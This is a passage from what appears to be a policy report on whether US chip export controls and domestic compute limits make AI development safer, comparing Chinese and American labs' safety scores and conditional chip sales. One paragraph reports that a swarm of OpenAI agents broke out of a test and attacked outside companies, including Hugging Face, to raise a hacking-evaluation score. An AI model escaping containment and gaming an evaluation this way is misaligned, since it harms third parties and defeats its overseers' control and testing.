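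This work is similar in kind to what the leading American companies publish, but a state-backed laboratory led it, not the companies that release China's most popular models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Consistent with this, Graylin and colleagues heard at the conference in Shanghai that Chinese labs generally treated safety as complying with rules and that loss of control hardly featured in their plans.

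Some companies have done more since the index closed. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected security partners could use it during that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

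Z.ai's two-week delay was a modest precaution, given that the company had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights once they were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts the delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting software. Still, a delay puts a company at a disadvantage in a race, and Moonshot's decision in October to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro was the second such precaution within three months.

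TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a high-level unit at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The new department is weaker evidence of safety practices because its listed tasks are mostly finding, cleaning and generating training data.

### xAI and Mistral as a test of the link with chips

Companies free of chip limits do not consistently have better safety practices than companies subject to them, which suggests that the limits are not the main cause of weak practice. The three American leaders do better, but xAI, which has some of the largest AI data centres in the world, scores below Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral, which can legally buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, comes last.

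xAI's position below the two Chinese companies depends on a single area. Without current harms, the average of a company's other five areas is

(6 × overall score − current-harms score) / 5

The institute publishes only a letter grade for each area, so the result is a range: 0.66–0.72 for Z.ai, 0.64–0.70 for Alibaba and 0.64–0.78 for xAI. On plans, testing and openness, xAI, which has abundant chips, therefore scores about the same as Z.ai and Alibaba, which have to work around American chip controls.

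Mistral is a less clear case because it faces no ban but has far less money than the American leaders, and so probably less compute. Its low score is evidence that a company can neglect safety without any export controls, but not that a shortage of compute is harmless.

Among the three Chinese companies, tighter restrictions don't go with lower grades either. Z.ai is on the Entity List, yet it has the highest score. DeepSeek is no more restricted than Z.ai but scores about half as much. With only three companies, this is weak evidence against the critics' explanation.

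### Other reasons for weak practice

A company's age by itself does not explain much of its score. All three companies with failing grades started in 2023, and a young company trying to catch up has had less time to hire safety staff and write policies, and may see both as things to add later. But Anthropic, which has the highest score, started only two years earlier.

Company size explains even less of the difference in safety scores. Alibaba is a large company with its own cloud business, yet it scores the same as Z.ai, which an analyst quoted by eWeek described as on "a completely unsustainable commercial footing". Meta is larger still and gets a D+.

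Differences in leadership fit the evidence better than differences in access to chips. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, while Mistral's leaders have been dismissive of frontier risks. Meta was the only company whose score rose between the two editions, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to those risks after its leadership changed. Meta's access to chips was never restricted, so chip restrictions cannot explain its improvement.

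Legal requirements probably also influence which companies publish safety frameworks. The five companies that have done so are all American, and all of them updated or expanded their frameworks as deadlines approached under American state laws and the EU's AI Act. They include xAI, which showed little other sign of interest in safety. Chinese companies had no similar deadline at home. Mistral, however, is based in the European Union and still has no framework. Rules can also lead companies to publish frameworks with little substance, as the criticism of xAI's suggests. The reviewers thought that even the leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause development.

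### Did the restrictions make Chinese labs less careful?

The most direct testimony for the critics comes from the conference in Shanghai, where several people told Graylin and colleagues that American restrictions undermine safety because labs with too few chips have less computing power for testing and are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible, since thorough tests of an AI agent can take many long runs, and a lab that cannot serve its paying customers will be reluctant to divert chips to testing.

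But people in the Chinese industry have a strong interest in this argument. At the same conference, the goodwill gesture they most often asked for was removal from American restriction lists. The account gives no example of a lab dropping a test for lack of chips. It also describes labs that already find the government's safety rules burdensome and rarely think about loss of control, so it is doubtful that they would spend extra compute on such tests.

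Much of the safety work that the Chinese companies lack would require very little compute. Three of the index's areas (safety frameworks, governance and information sharing) contain 18 of the 37 indicators, covering matters such as who can stop a release, how employees can report a danger and whether a company tells the public what its model is supposed to do. No Chinese company scored above a D in any of these areas. A chip shortage might explain why a company runs few tests, but not why it has no whistleblowing policy. Falling behind might also make managers impatient with all safety work, including work that needs little compute, but that pressure would apply to any company behind the leaders, whatever the reason, and xAI and Mistral are behind as well.

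The timing of the scores also gives the critics little support. The institute published its first index in November 2024, two years after the first chip controls, so there are no earlier grades for comparison. The average score of the three Chinese companies fell by 0.30 between the winter and summer editions. But Washington had loosened its rules in January 2026 by opening the way to sales of H200 chips, and xAI's score fell by more even though it faced no restrictions. This is only a rough check, because few H200s may have reached China by June. The next edition will allow a better one, since it should include evidence from after limits on rented computing took effect in November. If the restrictions make labs less careful, companies that relied on computing abroad should cut back on testing more than those with their own chips.

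On present evidence, Chinese labs under compute restrictions are less careful than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at least in their observable practices. They are not clearly less careful than xAI, and Z.ai and Alibaba do better than Mistral. The restrictions may have reduced testing slightly, but company leadership and laws that impose few requirements on severe risks explain weak safety practices more convincingly. The composition effect therefore depends on who gains the share of frontier work that Chinese labs lose. The average risk of that work should fall if the share goes to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but there is little reason to expect any improvement if it goes to xAI.

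## Limits on computing for American developers

Export controls mostly reduce the computing available to developers with weaker safety practices. A limit inside the United States would also reduce it for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies with the best safety scores, so the critics' claim applies most directly to a domestic limit. No national cap on training compute is in force, so its effects can only be predicted. The existing limits are state and local restrictions on data centres, most of them only months old.

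Whether a limit on careful developers backfires depends on how much of their work others take up. Suppose the limited developer gives up W units of frontier work, each carrying risk rₐ, and other developers take on a fraction f of that work at risk r_b. Total risk changes by

W × (f × r_b − rₐ)

Total risk rises only if f is greater than rₐ / r_b. With the earlier illustrative values of 1 for a careful developer and 3 for a less careful one, the limit raises total risk once less careful developers take up more than a third of the work. If equally careful developers take up the work, total risk does not rise.

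### The proposals and their status

| Limit | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's executive order | State environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more | In force since July 2026 |
| Local ballot measures | Data centres in one town or county | Voters chose restrictions in 40 of 41 contests in November 2026 |
| Federal data centre moratorium | Building and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide | In committee in both houses in late August 2026 |
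| Superintelligence ban | Development of the most advanced AI | Unveiled in September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, or in what goes into developing them | Discussion draft |

Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that New York's pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, which the governor expects to take about a year. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. It also does not affect local permits, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. In May, data centres that would draw nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections in the state, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium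 Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

These limits have little to do with AI safety. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land and noise. Four Ohio towns banned data centres above 25 megawatts and five banned them altogether. Texas could be the next large state to act. Its governor-elect called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

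The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would go much further. It would halt work, including on half-finished buildings, at any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and at any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or racks that can each draw 20 kilowatts. The freeze would last until Congress had required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers from losing jobs to AI, shared the industry's wealth with the public, set environmental and labour conditions for new sites, and expressly lifted the moratorium. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor. The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI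 data center moratorium* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

A second Sanders bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written with Representative Greg Casar, covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of how much compute went into them. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of advanced AI below that level until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass.

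The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, is more moderate and has a better chance of passing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Those inputs would presumably include compute. The draft would also put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. There are two rival bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

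The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If effective compute at the frontier keeps growing about twelvefold a year, it would rise roughly 40-fold in that time. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help all these bills, but the bills would still need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight.

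### What a cap on training compute would catch

Caps on training usually limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications in a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites 10²⁵ FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often mention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives 10²⁶ as the usual threshold at the time. So far, crossing either threshold has meant extra scrutiny, such as reporting and testing, and no government has used either as a hard limit.

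A standard approximation shows what a hard limit would do:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

A cap of 10²⁵ would have stopped Meta's model in 2024 but allowed a far more capable one from DeepSeek in 2026, although this formula leaves out some arithmetic that could affect the comparison. A fixed cap is therefore loosest for the developers with the most efficient methods, and it loosens for everyone over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, regulators would have to lower the cap from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴ within two years to keep the same limit on capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an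 expert panel lower the cap whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than any earlier model needed.

Limits on the size of a cluster have a different weakness. The figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite is 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, so the limit comes to

10²⁰ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At 40% of its theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, and one with only 1,000 H100s would do so in under ten months. A regulator enforcing a cap on training runs would have to watch clusters much smaller than the ones these proposals single out.

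### Who would gain

Google, Meta and xAI own much of the computing power they train on, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, including Google. Epoch AI's comparison of Colossus 2, built for xAI's models, with Horinger implies that Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than half of what Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for all of China at the end of 2025.

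A cap on new sites would favour developers that had already finished building. xAI, which has the lowest safety scores of the leading American developers, would keep Colossus 2 and lose only its future expansion. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for a fixed stock of rented chips, some of them owned by rivals such as Google, which could serve its own researchers first if capacity ran short. Average risk looks likely to rise if xAI gains the most, and to stay roughly the same if Google does. Estimating the size of the change requires comparable figures for all five companies' computing capacity, split between owned and rented chips and between finished and unfinished sites.

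Work could also move abroad. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would fill about 20 sites the size of Colossus 2, and if American data centres could not take the chips, Nvidia would look for buyers elsewhere. Gulf states have the money and energy for large data centres, and OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. A moratorium that applied only in the United States would benefit the companies with the most capacity in such places, and any foreign developer able to buy the surplus chips.

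Sanders's moratorium bill is meant to close this route by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The laws it describes include a local veto over new sites, a ban on subsidies and a requirement for union jobs. Few if any countries would qualify soon, so the ban would extend the freeze to Europe, Japan and the Gulf. However, foreign sites could still use the chips they already had, and China could keep making its own.

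A cap on training runs would most constrain the companies planning the largest ones. Smaller developers would have time to catch up to the cap. The leaders could use their spare chips for experiments, serving customers and, unless the rule counted it, longer reinforcement learning after the main run, so they would keep some of the benefit of having more chips. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower gap makes the leader less careful. But the model leaves out another effect of an effective cap, which is that it would keep every developer below a certain level.

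A rule that applied to only one company would be the most likely to backfire, because customers can quickly switch to a rival's model. The SAFE AI Act could come close to such a rule if CAISI let each company propose its own bounds and then enforced them. A cautious company might propose a slow rate and an ambitious one a fast rate, and the law would hold each to the rate it proposed. Setting the same bounds for every company would avoid this problem.

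Limits in one state mostly affect where companies build. A developer refused a permit in New York can apply in another state, so it loses time and money more than compute, unless many states act at once. A state law on the models themselves is harder to avoid because it can apply to any company that wants customers there. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add such laws.

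### Would foreign rivals take the lead?

The standard objection to any of these limits is that China would keep developing AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. It also quotes Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Two company leaders quoted in the findings of the U.S. Senate moratorium bill set a similar condition for slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did.

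Supporters of a pause can reply that export controls keep Chinese developers short of chips. King's projection gives China less than a twentieth of the compute that the United States owns. If American compute stopped growing altogether, the time China would need to draw level would depend on its own growth:

doubling every year: log 20 / log 2 ≈ 4.3 years

quadrupling every year: log 20 / log 4 ≈ 2.2 years

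Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than China's share of compute suggests, so they could catch up sooner. American developers with a fixed stock of chips would still gain from better algorithms, at about 44% of the recent pace. A rival six months behind that somehow kept up the full pace would close the gap in

6 / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 11 months

If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would catch up in six months, but pulling ahead would be harder. Chinese developers have come this far partly by using published methods and, allegedly, the outputs of American models, neither of which would take them past the frontier. To go further, they would need large training runs of their own, and the chips for those are scarce.

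By these rough numbers, a pause of a few months would erase much of the United States' lead in models but would be unlikely to put China ahead, while a freeze of several years probably would. Trump argues against a pause, but his claim that America leads China "by a lot" better supports a short one. The calculation assumes that export controls stay in place. A moratorium without an export ban would leave Nvidia with chips to sell, which would add to the pressure to loosen those controls.

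Another reply is that a uniform cap would bind careless American companies along with careful ones. This addresses the worry about xAI but not the one about China. Binding every American company is also the main advantage of a law over a voluntary pause. In Gan's race model, holding all three labs to a slow pace reduced the risk much more than holding only one.

### Caps that would bind everyone

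An international cap would answer the objection about China if governments could enforce it. Under Belfield's plan, an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar countries without certification from importing advanced chips, so a developer that moved to an unregulated country would find no advanced chips there. Belfield argues that chips could be easier to police than nuclear technology, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the main nuclear export list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

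Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, would build more of the enforcement into the hardware. Some chips would be unable to exceed a set amount of training, or would stop working without a renewed licence. Others could connect only to a fixed set of neighbouring chips, so they could not join a larger cluster. A global registry would track each chip from factory to user, sellers would check who their customers were, and production quotas would limit the total supply. If the hardware limits worked, a developer would gain nothing by moving a chip to another country.

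Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the hardware changes are not ready. Even if manufacturers added them tomorrow, the millions of chips already in data centres would lack them, so inspectors would have to find and monitor those chips for years. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, which weakens both plans, as Belfield concedes about his own.

The incentive in Belfield's plan would also weaken over time. China would gain most from certified access to foreign chips while Huawei's output is a few percent of Nvidia's, and less as its own factories improved. Washington would have to accept inspections too, and Roll Call reports that Trump told the United Nations he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The next day, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, called for a narrower agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections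 and safety standards". That agreement would not cap compute, but if the two governments later agreed on a cap, each could use the inspections to check whether the other was keeping to it.

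## Selling chips with safety or security conditions

Belfield's plan would offer countries chips in return for regulating AI. The United States has written two sets of rules for supplying chips with conditions, first for most of the world and then for China. Conditions that made buyers more careful could improve safety more than refusing to sell, but so far they have mostly covered who uses the chips and where.

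### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred from buying them. Every other country faced a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027.

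A data-centre operator could exceed its country's cap by becoming a "validated end user". To qualify, it needed a good record or a credible plan on physical, cyber and personnel security, compliance with export law and respect for human rights. It also had to have no ties to foreign military or intelligence users. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

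Securing model weights is one sign of a careful developer, so these terms did touch on safety practice. The human rights condition also shows that BIS was willing to make access depend on a buyer's conduct. But the offer excluded data centres in China, so it gave labs there no reason to change their practices.

BIS officials were told on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to begin, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the order not to enforce was itself a rule covered by the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS had not submitted the order to Congress. The November 2026 rule on rented computing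 removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, Morrison Foerster reports. Because the rule's security terms were not enforced, nobody knows whether they would have worked.

### The terms for H200s

The rule of January 2026 opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The exporter has to make nine certifications, which the Federal Register (2026) sets out in full and the table groups by subject:

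| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| American supply | Sales figures and specifications; no delay to American orders; no diversion of factory capacity |
| Volume | Computing power sent to China is at most half of what American customers have received in the same chip |
| Buyers | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no party on the Entity List |
| Remote users | The buyer's procedures for screening customers, and a list of intended cloud users from China, Russia and six other places |
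| Trained models | Cloud providers and their customers will not pass on weights to undisclosed users without permission |
| Site | A description of the buyer's physical security |
| Chip testing | An independent American laboratory will check each shipment |

Under the volume limit, China can receive at most a third of the combined American and Chinese supply of a chip. The laboratory may test a sample of each shipment. It checks the chips' speed, memory and connections but does not examine any AI model.

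TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the testing also requires them to pass through the United States, where they face a 25% tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that President Trump tied the tariff to his promise to allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue. Chips for American data centres are exempt from the tariff.

Case-by-case review applies only to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. The rule is therefore more lenient towards data centres in China, where foreign inspectors would have the least access, than towards Chinese-owned ones abroad.

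### Has any licence required a safety test?

No published American chip rule appears to have made a licence depend on testing a model for dangerous abilities. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary of the Diffusion Rule by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, refers to "safety and security mitigations", but the requirements quoted above are about security, legal compliance, human rights and military ties. The January 2026 rule does not require a safety framework, outside evaluation or incident reports. Individual licences can carry further, unpublished terms, and Nvidia describes its own as "subject to strict conditions", so an unpublished safety requirement remains possible.

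The condition on trained models comes closest. It covers cloud providers and their customers. Read literally, it would stop a lab from publishing the weights of a model trained on H200s rented from Alibaba, because anyone could download them and no licence could list every user in advance. But BIS doesn't discuss publication in its explanation of the rule, and the condition sits among others meant to keep military users away from the chips. The condition also wouldn't cover a lab that bought H200s and used them only for its own work.

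The ban on Entity List companies prevents Z.ai from buying these chips or renting them in China, but it doesn't apply to DeepSeek, which has a much lower safety score. A rule that rewarded safety practice would probably have favored Z.ai over DeepSeek.

### How many chips China received

The 2025 relaxation mostly restored access that Chinese companies had recently lost. They could buy Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, and the US government began approving sales again in August. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October.

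The 2026 relaxation was much larger on paper. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on applications and approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, which AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports. The table adds later figures from two news organisations, Reuters and The Information:

| Stage | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters asked to ship | More than 3.4 million | House committee |
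| Washington approved | 879,000 | House committee |
| Beijing considered allowing, July 2026 | Possibly fewer than 200,000 | The Information |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Reuters |
| Several large internet companies received | About 10,000 each | Reuters |

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. No H200s had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress there had been "very few" shipments. That month Beijing told leading companies they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained what they needed the chips for, as The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

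Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) say Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under American export rules, so it is one of the few places that could satisfy both governments.

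Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not say why. At an assumed $20,000 to $40,000 each, those sales would amount to 60,000 to 120,000 chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $12 billion at those prices, so Nvidia had presumably not yet recorded most of them as sales.

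Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each H200 counts as one H100, the chips sold in that quarter would have added only 3 to 6% to that total, while all the approved chips together would have added over 40%. Beijing's own restriction on imports accounted for most of the difference.

### Easier access as a test

If a chip shortage makes labs less careful, labs that received H200s should have become more careful than labs that did not. The relaxation allows only a very rough comparison.

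The first problem is timing, because the main deliveries came between July and October, after the summer safety index had closed. Moonshot usually makes one major release every six months, so many models trained on the new chips would not be out yet.

The two buyers reported to have received chips, ByteDance and Tencent, are also missing from the index. The closest thing to a known change at either company is ByteDance's new data and safety department, and nothing links it to the H200s. The clearest precautions of the period came from other labs. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model in October. The terms barred Z.ai from buying H200s, so licensed chips cannot explain its decision, and the reports do not name Moonshot as a buyer. A simpler explanation is that both labs had just built models that were unusually good at exploiting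 software.

An extra 10,000 chips would greatly ease a small lab's shortage, since at the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, they could train a model like V4-Pro in about five weeks. ByteDance, which also trains on rented chips abroad, would benefit much less. Either company might use all the new chips to train a larger model and none for testing, because it would still be under pressure to catch up. In that case, a continued lack of testing would not prove that the shortage had been harmless.

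A better study would follow ByteDance and Tencent, along with similar companies that have no H200s, over the next year and compare the tests each company publishes with those it published before July 2026. The results could still mislead, because Beijing chose which companies could buy the chips and may have favoured those that already cooperated with regulators.

### Influence over buyers

Jensen Huang, who lobbied for the H200 sales and resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, has long argued that selling chips to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on American technology. Their preference for training on Nvidia's chips supports the argument somewhat. But any safety benefit from this dependence would come from what Washington asked for in return.

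So far the US government has asked mainly for money and for limits on military use. Trump announced the H200 sales after a summit with President Xi Jinping, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, opposed a bill to restrict them. Sacks endorsed a post saying that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", ArcaMax reports. That is an argument for keeping chips as a bargaining tool. No Chinese lab is known to have made a safety commitment as a result of the bargaining.

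Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It argues that smuggling and better algorithms will get around any single control, and that Washington's reversals make it hard for allies to plan. The reversals also make it hard for Chinese buyers to plan. Washington reversed its restriction on the H20 within four months, then approved sales of the H200, which Nvidia stopped shipping within a year. A Chinese lab that has seen this has good reason to prepare for Huawei's chips even while it buys Nvidia's, which reduces the US influence that chip sales were supposed to preserve.

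The Chinese government limited H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology. This is an even bigger problem for the argument for selling chips, because the United States cannot use them to obtain safety promises if the Chinese government won't let companies take delivery.

Another hope is that selling chips would allow for talks on safety. A government that wants another country's labs to accept inspections will probably have to offer something in return, and chips are among the few things the United States has that Chinese labs badly want.

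### Rivals and enforcement

Opponents in Congress argue that the sales would strengthen China's AI capabilities. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that his committee then voted 42–2 for a bill to tighten licensing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, objected to the H20 sales in 2025, saying the chip had played "a significant role" in DeepSeek's rise, according to Wccftech. In November 2026 he said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce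 Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The illustrative numbers from the start of the report show how much safety a sale would have to buy. There, a restriction cut the less careful developer from 30 units of frontier work to about 12, while the careful one kept doing 70. If selling chips restored the 30 units, total risk would stay at its restricted level only if the buyer's risk per unit fell from 3 to

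(107 − 70) / 30 ≈ 1.2

The buyer would have to become almost as careful as the careful developer, whose risk is 1. If the aim were only to keep the average risk unchanged, the buyer's risk would have to fall to 2. Security terms that protect weights but don't change testing are unlikely to lower the buyer's risk to either level.

Critics also doubt that the government enforces the existing terms. Chris McGuire, a former US official, pointed out that over 30% of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's military, and questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the licences. His figure reflects approvals more than deliveries, and the Pentagon's list is separate from the one that bars sales. Enforcement is still a problem, because the exporter makes the certifications, often from information the buyer supplies, and although BIS promises to check them,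 the rule sets up no inspections of data centres in China. Mast supports the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that chips remain in authorised places, because he wants "confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*). Verifying a chip's location would not show what model it is training.

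Some safety conditions would be easier to check than the existing terms. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety framework, or released dangerous-capability test results with a model, without entering its data centre. BIS could refuse the next shipment to a company that broke these conditions, though the chips already delivered would keep working. Renting out computing would give more continuous control, because the owner can cut off a customer at any time. BIS could require model testing under the licences that large rentals now need, but the published rule does not do so.

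## Whether the American lead has been used for safety work

Chip controls could improve safety without any promises from Chinese buyers if American developers used their lead to work more carefully. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips to build. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. That essay was mainly about which countries should lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

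Supporters of the controls say that holding Chinese developers back lets American companies stop to fix a dangerous fault without losing the lead. A company whose nearest rival is a year behind can stop for six months and still be first, which it could not do if the rival were a week behind.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI progress sped up sharply in the summer of 2026, he says, because models increasingly help build their successors. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test and attacked outside companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to raise their score on a hacking evaluation. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce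 the danger if researchers used the time to make models safer.

### How long the lead is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the lead by comparing the date each major open-weight model became available to download with the earliest date a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on the same index. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is also a fair measure of the American lead over China. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison with its own index, and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 provide a US government estimate.

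| Estimate | What it compares with closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's general abilities, on release of its weights | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | The same model a month later | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General abilities of the best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
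| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General abilities | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |

Some of the differences come from timing. Between releases, the gap grows by a day every day, so Raschka's figure rose from 64 to 93 days although neither model had changed. If he had counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap would have been 52 days. Epoch AI's average covers most of a year, so it includes weaker models than Moonshot's latest.

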